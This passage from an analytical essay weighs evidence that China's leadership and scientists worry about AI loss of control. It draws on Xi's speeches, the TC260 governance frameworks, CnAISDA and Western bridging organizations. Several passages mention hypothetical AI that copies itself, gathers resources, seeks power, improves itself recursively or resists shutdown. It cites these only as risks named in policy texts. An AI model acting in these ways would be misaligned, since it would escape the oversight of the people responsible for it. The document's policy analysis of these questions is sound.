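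Ding gave his warning in answer to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. Ding's prepared speech, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), mentioned AI three times, always as something to develop or share more widely. Concordia AI's newsletter nevertheless led its issue *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) with his answer. The answer deserved attention because a leader of his rank didn't have to volunteer a warning. But a country trying to catch up has a competitive reason to tell the country ahead not to race, so a frightened government would be only slightly more likely than a calculating one to make the remark.

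Xi spoke at greater length on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, the leaders hear a lecture and Xi then gives his views. Zheng Nanning, an engineering professor, gave the lecture. Outsiders have no transcript. The fullest public account is a report by the state news agency, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session.

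That report is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Its headline is about self-reliance and applications. One of its eight paragraphs, about a tenth of the words, deals with danger. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" but didn't specify the risks. He called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The other paragraphs cover chips, basic research, data, talent, industrial policy and help for poorer countries.

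Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the line on monitoring and emergency response one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far. That description is fair, and the line is a real advance on the plenum's ten words. But monitoring and emergency response would also suit a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the line is better evidence of concern about large accidents in general than about systems that resist control. The newsletter Sinocism read the same report as more proof that China and the United States were building separate AI systems past "the point of no return". That reading is closer to what the meeting was about, judging by the share of words.

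The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI counted 13 proposals and summarized those on safety: risk assessment, shared testing platforms, a system for exchanging information about threats, more money for safety research, and guidelines for open-source developers. Its list does not include loss of control. Concordia AI praised the plan's detail but noted that the central government had not issued it directly and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out. Premier Li Qiang's speech opening the conference is more relevant, because he said that humanity should always control AI. Officials published only a summary of the speech, and it closely resembles what he had said the year before.

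Later summaries can make this record look more uniform than it is. In one sentence of *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) credit the Initiative, the Action Plan and both frameworks with principles that address "technological loss of control", but that phrase probably describes an appendix to the second framework.

### The two governance frameworks

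The first framework came from TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from its use. Its long list ends with the risk that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the part about seeking power as a risk of AI "seeking to compete with humans for control" and calls it a "final flourish". The risks listed earlier include state secrets leaking, biased outputs, foreign governments blocking supply chains, and new ideas about work and childbirth that upset the social order.

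The warning about software that copies itself and gathers resources can only be about loss of control, whatever the other entries are about, because censors have no need for such a warning. A reader who knows that *anquan* often means censorship could reasonably miss this and read the whole document as being about censorship, especially since it also mentions "ideological security". The warning's position suggests that the drafters thought the danger was remote or included it for completeness, but this is still the first of these texts to describe the danger in recognizable detail.

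Version 2.0, published a year later, gave the subject more prominence. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control, and its first principle is that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" through controls at critical stages of a system. The emergency switches, reserved for "extreme situations", are a concrete engineering response to the worry. The regulator's own experts also explained the document in these terms. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it brings existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework is meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things. Wang's laboratory belongs to the same small circle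 of institutes as many of the scientists who signed the joint statements, so his comment is stronger evidence that this circle has access to the regulator's platform than that the worry has spread beyond it.

One line in version 2.0 also applies "loss of control" to the spread of expertise in missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which could mislead anyone who searches for the phrase. The line concerns terrorists getting dangerous knowledge from an AI system that works as built, and the proposed remedy is to keep such material out of the training data. This is a catastrophic risk from misuse, so it supports a different argument for cooperation.

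The other large addition concerns open models. Beijing has generally encouraged them, and Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it, and open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The proposed remedy is disappointing, because the document calls only for more careful assessment of how flaws spread. It doesn't suggest that companies should ever keep a model's weights private. A serious fear of misuse or escape might lead to that step, but it would hurt Chinese firms.

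Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this. Standards for labelling AI-generated content came into force within about a year of the first version, and ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. But the labelling standards deal with content, and the measures against loss of control hadn't gone through the same process by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote.

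The intended audience for TC260's framework also matters. Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly domestic. The regulator released version 2.0 during China's own Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations a week later, where China presented something else. The first version had also already led to new standards at home. Other evidence would suit a document written to impress foreigners. According to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the purpose was to implement Xi's Initiative and promote agreement among governments, companies and others. Both versions came with an official English translation, and in its statement on the second, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), the regulator looks forward to multilateral cooperation. Sheehan and Singer's case is still fairly convincing,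 and it makes the passages on loss of control more credible, because China would gain little credit abroad by warning its own engineers.

### Xi says "loss of control"

Until 2026 the clearest language about loss of control came from the third rank, but that year Xi began to use stronger words himself. In January he warned about future technologies in general at another Politburo study session. On 8 July, in a mostly cheerful speech to Chinese scientists, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) argues that he had gone from suggesting that AI might go wrong to suggesting that it is going wrong.

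DigiChina's *Forum* on his speech at that year's World AI Conference identifies it as his first known mention of "loss of control" (*shikong*) as a risk specific to AI, and says the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. It also notes that he separated "inherent" risks from secondary ones, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. But it says that neither this speech nor other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers do.

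This is the strongest official evidence for claim 2, stronger than all the earlier sentences about "human control" combined. Those mostly repeated a formula in use since 2021, so readers learned little from each new use. Xi had not used the word *shikong* in his earlier public remarks on AI, and he chose to add it. If a premier's general remark about safe AI has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, Xi's explicit phrase might have a ratio of 2, which would raise a belief of 50% to 67%. Both ratios are guesses. The ratio for Xi's phrase would be higher if he had said it only to officials, because a leader might want to reassure foreign scientists and diplomats. But the January session suggests that he says alarming things at home as well.

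### The China Media Project's objection

Alex Colville of China Media Project, responding to earlier work by Sheehan and by Singer, thinks Western readers of these texts are fooling themselves. He accepts that scientists and officials should talk about catastrophic risks, but argues that "AI safety" in China means political security first, and he points to the rules companies must follow. The 2025 standard whose list of risks begins with "core socialist values" requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A sample set of questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Companies must file a public model with the regulator and meet the standards before they can legally launch it.

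Colville also asked three approved models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some, along with official initiatives. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, it denied that there was any such process. This was a small test, but the answers are consistent with the written rules. The companies behind these models had signed or helped write the documents that Western analysts cite as signs of agreement on safety.

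Sheehan and Singer don't dispute most of this. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. But they argue that concerns about open models, weapons and loss of control now also play a part. The two sides are largely describing different kinds of document. Colville relies on a standard that companies must meet before launch, while Sheehan and Singer rely on guidance that companies may ignore. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Chinese regulators require companies to guard against forbidden opinions but only advise them to guard against loss of control over AI.

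Colville's evidence therefore strongly suggests that Chinese and Western officials mean different things by "safety". An American negotiator who signs a text on "AI safety" that doesn't list specific dangers may find that it also covers censorship. His evidence against claim 2 is much weaker. The Party, which tests chatbots for their opinions on Taiwan, is unusually anxious about anything it cannot command, and an AI system that its operators couldn't control would be beyond the Party's control too. The argument would change if the regulator made companies test their models for self-copying or resistance to shutdown before filing them, because loss of control would then be part of the binding rules, which Colville regards as China's real policy.

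## Weigh the reports of organizations that bring the two sides together

Most Westerners who argue about Chinese AI policy cannot read Chinese, so they depend on a small number of specialists who can. Derek Thompson (2026) acknowledges this in *How China Thinks About AI*, for which he spent two weeks questioning a dozen experts and reading the primary texts they sent him. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on AI treaties, lists Matt Sheehan, the translator Jeff Ding, Concordia AI and ChinaTalk's circle among those who study China's domestic AI rules in depth. A magazine article, a podcast and a policy memo may therefore all rely on the same few people, and counting them as three sources repeats the mistake of counting Andrew Yao's five signatures as five worried scientists.

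Several of these specialists work for bridging organizations, which bring Chinese and Western AI experts together or explain one side to the other.

| Organization and base | Form or funding | Legal exposure in China | Access | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, Beijing | "Social enterprise" | Direct, since its office is there | Leading Chinese scientists, UN bodies, American AI companies | AI safety and governance, including international cooperation |
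| Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS, outside China | Non-profit | When it holds meetings in China | Senior scientists on both sides | Reduce extreme risks from AI |
| Carnegie's China AI Initiative, Washington | Think tank with outside donors | When its analysts do fieldwork | Chinese experts and Western officials | Explain China's AI sector from Chinese sources |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Washington and Beijing | Brookings cites "a diverse array of funders" | Direct for Tsinghua, slight for Brookings | Former US officials and Chinese academics | Lower the risk of unintended conflict |
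| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, United States | Non-profit think tank | Slight | Mainly published texts | Reduce risks from advanced AI through policy research |

### Access and its price

Concordia has the closest access and the most to lose. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker and a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, previously worked with the foreign-policy scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists Tse on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, along with Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen.

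These contacts presumably let Concordia hear things that outsiders don't, but Concordia also takes part in the debate it reports on. Concordia AI reported that, at the 2024 Seoul summit, Tse called for international red lines for safety testing. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group's American meetings also covered how countries might coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems.

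Chinese law gives the authorities leverage over foreign groups too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and that money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. It also reports that since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. Anyone who convenes foreign scientists in Beijing or Shanghai therefore needs the goodwill of a Chinese institution.

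American law adds another risk. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Talking with the academy is still legal, but AI Frontiers pointed out that the limits on discussing technical subjects are unclear enough to discourage people from doing so.

Funding is harder to trace, because readers can't tell from the descriptions "social enterprise" and "a diverse array of funders" who pays for a particular report. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", but EconoTimes found no figures to test this.

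### What the Brookings–Tsinghua talks produced

Brookings and Tsinghua have held Track 2 talks (unofficial talks between experts or former officials) on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former US officials who take part, discuss them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other.

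According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the most tangible result is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It isn't binding, but it is useful because terms such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", are hard to translate.

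The talks' wider influence is hard to establish. Edelman says officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and hope outsiders will supply ideas, which governments can then pick up or disown. This deniability makes it safe to float an idea, but it also means no one outside government can know whether a later policy came from the talks.

Edelman and Hass mostly describe worries about accidental war and about hackers or bioterrorists using AI. These worries support cooperation against misuse and escalation, but they add little evidence that Chinese experts or leaders fear loss of control. Edelman also finds it significant that people in Beijing now say AI is advancing faster than their own government can keep up. He doesn't say who told him this or when, so readers can't verify it.

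### Carnegie's paper of August 2024

In his 2024 essay for Carnegie, Sheehan wrote of "mounting evidence" that China shares the concern about extreme risks from AI. He based this on "a growing number" of research papers, public statements and government documents, but gave no totals. He listed examples in chronological order, from about 2020 to the summer of 2024, and identified only two research papers individually. He also wrote, without giving figures, that Chinese work on technical safety was increasing, and that most of it came from leading universities and relatively little from companies.

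Of the two papers, the one Gao Wen co-wrote in 2021 deserves more attention than it gets. Gao directs a major AI laboratory and had lectured the Politburo on AI. He and his colleagues argued that if an AI system began to improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Unlike Yao and Xue, who helped write the 2023 paper, Gao is not among the 25 Chinese signatories of the first four IDAIS statements, so his paper is evidence from someone outside that group. But Sheehan also reports that in July 2024 Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, which suggests that he didn't see the danger as urgent.

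Sheehan doesn't explain how he chose his examples, or how many eminent Chinese scientists had said nothing or disagreed. Examples gathered this way can show that the concern existed and that similar language had reached particular offices by particular dates, but not how common the concern was, so his conclusion about "China" goes beyond them. His caveats bring the claim closer to what the evidence supports. He calls the official signals after the Third Plenum mixed, grants that Beijing had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risk from a British summit, and judges that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

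Such caveats are easily lost when others repeat a claim. Three weeks later, the introduction to China Media Project's interview with Sheehan (Colville 2024, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*) described Chinese officials as "coming to terms with its existential capabilities". The introduction to Tse's interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Chinese AI*) credited China with elevating AI safety to "a top national security concern", though the plenum had given the subject half a sentence.

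Sheehan said in advance that his case would be stronger if a Chinese institution took on the role of the British and American safety institutes, whose main job was testing models. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but AI Frontiers noted that it was not yet set up to run significant tests of its own, so the condition was about half met.

### Concordia's count of papers

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition of its "State of AI Safety in China" report on 14 July. According to EconoTimes, Concordia found 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

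Monthly output therefore rose by nearly 60% in ten months and almost fourfold in two years. The comparison is rough because 15 is a six-month average, while 57 is the figure for a single month, which a conference deadline could inflate. The increase is probably still real, but it doesn't show whether safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research, which depends on how fast the rest has grown.

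"Frontier AI safety" is also a broad category. The 2024 edition's examples cover both loss of control, such as tests for "power-seeking" in language models, and the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry. Concordia concluded that year that the relevance and quality of Chinese safety research had "increased substantially". This is Concordia's own judgement. A count of papers can show that the amount of research grew, but testing claims about its relevance and quality would require reading the papers.

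The number of papers doesn't show how afraid researchers are, because they also write for grants and promotion, and engineers want products that work. University research also doesn't show what companies do. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested others privately. But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) also describe laboratories that treat safety more as a matter of compliance than as a research priority. The growth in papers is decent evidence that more Chinese academics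 study the problem, but very weak evidence that anyone will make sacrifices to address it.

Concordia's newsletter is easier to check than its paper count, because each item summarizes a particular document or event. When the US national security adviser visited Beijing in August 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* set the American and Chinese accounts of the talks side by side and linked to the Chinese one. But the newsletter's interpretations are sometimes generous. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* discusses a report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The report is mostly about data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread. Concordia took the report's proposals for limits on autonomy and ways to intervene as "suggesting some concern about loss of human control". They may suggest that, but the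 same measures would also help with ordinary errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

### Do they have a reason to find common ground?

Bodies that depend on access and favour engagement may find common ground whether or not there is much of it. Concordia holds its own forum at the World AI Conference, as Concordia AI reported in 2025, and could hardly do so if officials objected to its work. At Carnegie, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged the British foreign secretary to talk to Beijing about AI safety. He also convenes Track 2 dialogues himself, according to his biography in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026). If nobody in Beijing cared about the subject, he would have little to convene. Donors may share the same leaning. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, advertised for grantmakers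 with a China background in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*

An organization can slant its reports without lying, by translating the encouraging document first or giving a vague clause the benefit of the doubt. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a related complaint about Singer, who had seen "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading Chinese and American developers. It objects that the Party's aims for AI severely constrain what those Chinese companies and scientists can do.

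Defenders of these organizations reply that their work relies on Chinese primary texts, which anyone can look up. This is a good reply for documents, because a mistranslated Party decision would be easy to expose. But readers can't check interviews and closed meetings this way, and checking the texts an analyst chose won't reveal the ones he left out.

These analysts' published doubts are a better defence. In June 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) introduced CnAISDA as "a pivotal moment" for China's governance of advanced AI. In October, the same three wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action and that the safety of advanced AI was "a secondary priority" to development and growth. Elmgren and Guest have also written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so the October article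 expresses doubts held by people from two of the five organizations.

Singer and Sheehan (2025) are less hopeful still. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, they argue that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically behind and tightens political control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, for example, regulators drafted very strict rules for such systems, then softened them when scholars and companies objected. If that pattern holds, China's willingness to accept restraint may depend as much on its position in the race as on its view of the danger.

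Concordia also publishes unwelcome findings and doesn't simply repeat the official line. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely soon. *AI Safety in China #23* noted that a new legal clause on AI added no requirements. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Concordia's staff discussed a coordinated slowdown with Americans in October 2026, even though China's foreign ministry had recently dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

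Disappointing findings from an organization that favours engagement deserve more weight than its encouraging ones. Such an organization will probably report a hopeful statement from Beijing whether the fear behind the statement is deep or shallow, so the report is little evidence of how deep the fear is. It has less reason to publicize a disappointing statement.

### How to check a claim

In November 2026 the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, drew attention to an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A reader can check a claim like this in four steps:

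1. Find the Chinese original. The term here is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst". The English phrase may therefore sound closer to the Western debate than the Chinese does, though the warning about survival doesn't depend on it.
2. Date it. The article came out on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, when a warning about AI could also serve diplomacy.
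3. Identify the speaker's post. A Party journal ranks below a plenum decision or a speech by Xi, and a minister's byline would count for more than a professor's.
4. Look for a sceptic who has read the same text. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. A more cautious reading is that the journal was giving its own view and that policy had not changed. The article did not call for slowing down.

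## Establish whether the scientists speak for the Party-state

Leading Chinese scientists say they fear loss of control, and Xi has also used the phrase since July 2026. This may mean that the scientists speak for the leadership, or that the leadership listens to them. A warning from Andrew Yao is evidence about the Party-state, and not only about Yao, only if at least one of these is true.

A scientist who warns about AI can be one of three things to the leaders:

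- a messenger, who states a view they already hold
- an adviser, who gives them a view that may change theirs
- a tolerated speaker, whom they allow to talk because it makes no difference to them

Timing and content help to tell whether a scientist is a messenger, an adviser or a tolerated speaker. A messenger speaks after officials do and stays within what they have said. An adviser has an idea before officials do and has a known route to them, and the idea later appears in something they issue, ideally with a detail they would not have come up with themselves. A tolerated speaker keeps his job while continuing to say things that no official text adopts.

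*Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that sixteen Chinese scientific associations jointly called for a "people-centered" approach to AI and a fair, inclusive global framework in April 2026. The associations look like messengers for Beijing, which already held this position. A person's role can also vary by subject. Fu Ying signed joint warnings about AI, but in her article presenting CnAISDA she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open models, which are a Chinese strength.

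### How experts reach the leaders

The Politburo's study sessions are the most prestigious channel. The Politburo had held 144 by October 2020, on subjects from banking to Marxism, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021). A session lasts about two hours, most of it usually taken up by an expert's lecture. But according to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the expert and work on the lecture with him, sometimes through three dress rehearsals. One lecturer said he needed more than three months to prepare. The sessions mostly firm up and publicize views the leader already holds, so an invitation shows that Party staff found the lecturer suitable but is much weaker evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

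Xue Lan, who has lectured at three sessions, described livelier ones in an account that Tsinghua University published when Hu Jintao led the Party. He said the leaders took careful notes and had "heated discussions on various complex problems". Even if that was true under Hu, it may not be true under Xi.

Standards committees bring scientists closer to actual rules. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his deputies, Wei Kai, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and another comes from a police ministry research institute. At the first meeting Zhou urged the group to anticipate "frontier risks". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included AI agents, guardrails, human-like chatbots and data protection. Loss of control is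 not named among them, though some could cover it.

Wei's own academy has a similar gap between plans and practice. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

### Zheng Nanning before and after the Politburo

Zheng Nanning is the most useful case, because he briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and publicly warned about loss of control three months later. He works on computer vision and robotics, and is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* traces his work in AI to 1986. The state clearly trusts him, since he also leads the Education Ministry's plan for university courses in AI (Xi'an Jiaotong University, 2025, *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial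 intelligence*).

The public knows almost nothing about the briefing itself. The official report, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, records that Zheng gave a lecture and "put forth suggestions for work", but it doesn't include the suggestions.

In July he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where one of his slides dealt with safety. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement because each system helps build a more capable successor. Once AI managed its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI thought the speech notable because of the April briefing.

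The dates are consistent with three explanations. Zheng may have given the Politburo the same warning, which could have influenced Xi's remark that day about "unprecedented risks". He may instead have noticed in April that the leaders were worried, and felt free to give the warning in July. Or he may have added a slide for an audience that had also come to hear Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio.

The content is a little more helpful. Xi's published remarks in April did not mention self-improving AI, so Zheng was not simply repeating them. But there is little sign that Party staff picked him because they wanted to hear about loss of control. Concordia AI found that he had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before July, although ChinaTalk cites older, more general remarks in which he called AI a double-edged sword. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Helen Toner described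 him as an old-school researcher from outside the booming areas, and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments.

ChinaTalk is more hopeful, and points out that both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI, Zheng and Gao Wen, have been vocal about its risks. But Gao lectured in 2018 and co-wrote his paper on catastrophic AI in 2021, and Zheng also gave his explicit warning after his lecture. The lectures therefore don't show that any Politburo member heard either warning. Zheng was certainly an adviser on AI, but it is unknown whether he advised the leaders about loss of control.

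### Yao's access and Xue's

Andrew Yao has had the attention of China's top leaders. Xi sent him a public letter of praise, and in July 2025 Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. But Yao does not speak for the leadership, because his warnings go far beyond anything a Chinese leader has said. Singer and colleagues record that he told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

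It is harder to show that Yao advises on this subject. Xi's letter was about Yao's scientific work, which includes training many of the people who run China's AI start-ups, so it doesn't endorse his warnings. The official account of the meeting with Chen refers only generally to balancing development with safety and doesn't identify any particular danger.

Xue has the better record as an adviser. He lectured the Politburo on emergency management in November 2019, and in June 2020 he attended a public health symposium that Xi held with Premier Li Keqiang, as Tsinghua University reported. He also chaired the science ministry committee that issued wording on human control in 2021. That wording reappeared in Xi's Initiative, and Xi repeated it in July 2026.

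This is the best-documented example of language passing from a scientist's committee to Xi, but Xue's committee may have refined an idea that came from the Party leadership. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's forum that the Politburo's 2018 session had already called for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

### CnAISDA

The scientists' access became institutional in February 2025, when CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues describe months of rumours and competition beforehand, in which institutes in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding for the role and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. A coalition won the role, so the government didn't have to choose among its members. The state therefore didn't simply design and staff CnAISDA.

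The government had its own interest in the new institute. Other countries' safety institutes had formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the institute as China's attempt to "take a seat at the table". Huo Fupeng confirmed the state's support in July 2025. He heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency.

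CnAISDA now claims to represent China. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. At the meeting, Yao named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). So CnAISDA's members are at least partly messengers when they deal with foreigners. But nothing suggests that CnAISDA can order a company to test a model or make a regulator change a rule.

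Its founders also chose slightly different words for each audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. The English launch document proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warning of such systems but no thresholds. The English promise is firmer because a threshold is a line that a particular model can cross. But the Chinese version also mentions catastrophic and existential risks and calls for scientific agreement on red lines, so the founders weren't hiding their worry from Chinese readers.

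### One proposal followed through official texts

If the scientists are advisers, their proposals should later appear in official documents. The September 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice is a good starting point because its signatories made concrete requests. The table traces these requests through to Xi's (2026) Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*.

| Date | Text | What it contains | Source |
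|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS meeting, Venice | Emergency agreements between national authorities; red lines; proof of safety from developers | Concordia AI |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260's first framework | Tracking and sharing of AI safety incidents | Concordia AI |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch document | Early warning of catastrophic risks; agreement on red lines | Singer and colleagues |
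| 25 April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo session | Technology monitoring, early warning, emergency response | DigiChina |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Emergency response; mutually recognized safety tests; sharing of threat information | Concordia AI |
| 22 September 2025 | TC260's guide to AI emergencies | Emergency response, with only brief mention of the gravest risks | Concordia AI |
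| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response; measures "to forestall loss of control" | Xi |

The Venice meeting can't have led to TC260's first framework, which came out the day after the meeting ended. If the meeting influenced Xi at all, it did so slowly. Emergency preparedness first appeared in his published remarks seven and a half months after the meeting, and he didn't connect it with loss of control for another fifteen months.

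Xi took up only the part of the scientists' proposals that asked least of Chinese developers and the state. The scientists wanted agreements between countries, while Xi called for warning and response systems without saying that countries should coordinate them. His 2026 speech did not include the red lines, which had appeared in CnAISDA's document, or the demand that developers prove their models safe. The Action Plan kept some of the international content, including shared tests and threat information, but it was issued in the name of a conference.

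Even that part may not have come from Venice. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan that China revised in February 2025. In July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and for people to be able to press a "stop button", according to MIRI's memo. The official account of the 2020 health symposium also mentions improving "the early warning and response mechanism" for epidemics. These terms are ordinary in Chinese emergency management, so Xi's staff didn't need foreign scientists to suggest them.

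One of these precedents can be traced to Xue, however, since he chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms and emergency management is one of his subjects. He could have influenced official thinking for years without a joint statement. Scholars can also borrow wording from leaders. In spring 2026 legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed "monitoring, early warning, and emergency response" for the extreme risks of large models, a year after Xi had used the phrase without naming a danger. They may have been using his authority to promote a concern of their own.

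A term can lose its original meaning when it is borrowed, as "public good" seems to have. In July 2024 Xue was lead author of a report that called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning protection from the technology's dangers, and the Venice signatories took up the idea. In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be an international public good. Scott Singer, in DigiChina's forum, thought Xi had taken the term directly from statements like the Venice one. ChinaTalk agrees that the scientists may have influenced the wording, but points out that Xi meant the technology's benefits, in a passage about supplying it to poorer countries.

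Anyone who searches for such matches will probably find some. Suppose scientists make ten proposals, and each has a 20% chance of appearing in some official text within two years even if no official has read it (the numbers are invented). The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. A match on a distinctive detail, such as the demand that a third of AI research money go to safety, would be better evidence. The Action Plan calls for more spending on safety research, but Concordia AI's summary of it mentions no such share.

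### Do the leaders just let them talk?

Sceptics argue that scientists who voice their fears make China look responsible, and that Beijing can ignore whatever they sign because they hold no government office. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". Alvin Wang Graylin, reporting from Shanghai with colleagues in July 2026, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo, another contributor, was much more impressed by China's safety researchers, but he saw little evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release.

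Zeng Yi's case shows that the Party-state may tolerate a scientist's warnings without acting on them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. China did not pause, and its foreign ministry has since dismissed even a coordinated slowdown. Zeng's career didn't suffer, and in September 2024 Beijing's city government set up a safety institute with him as its head.

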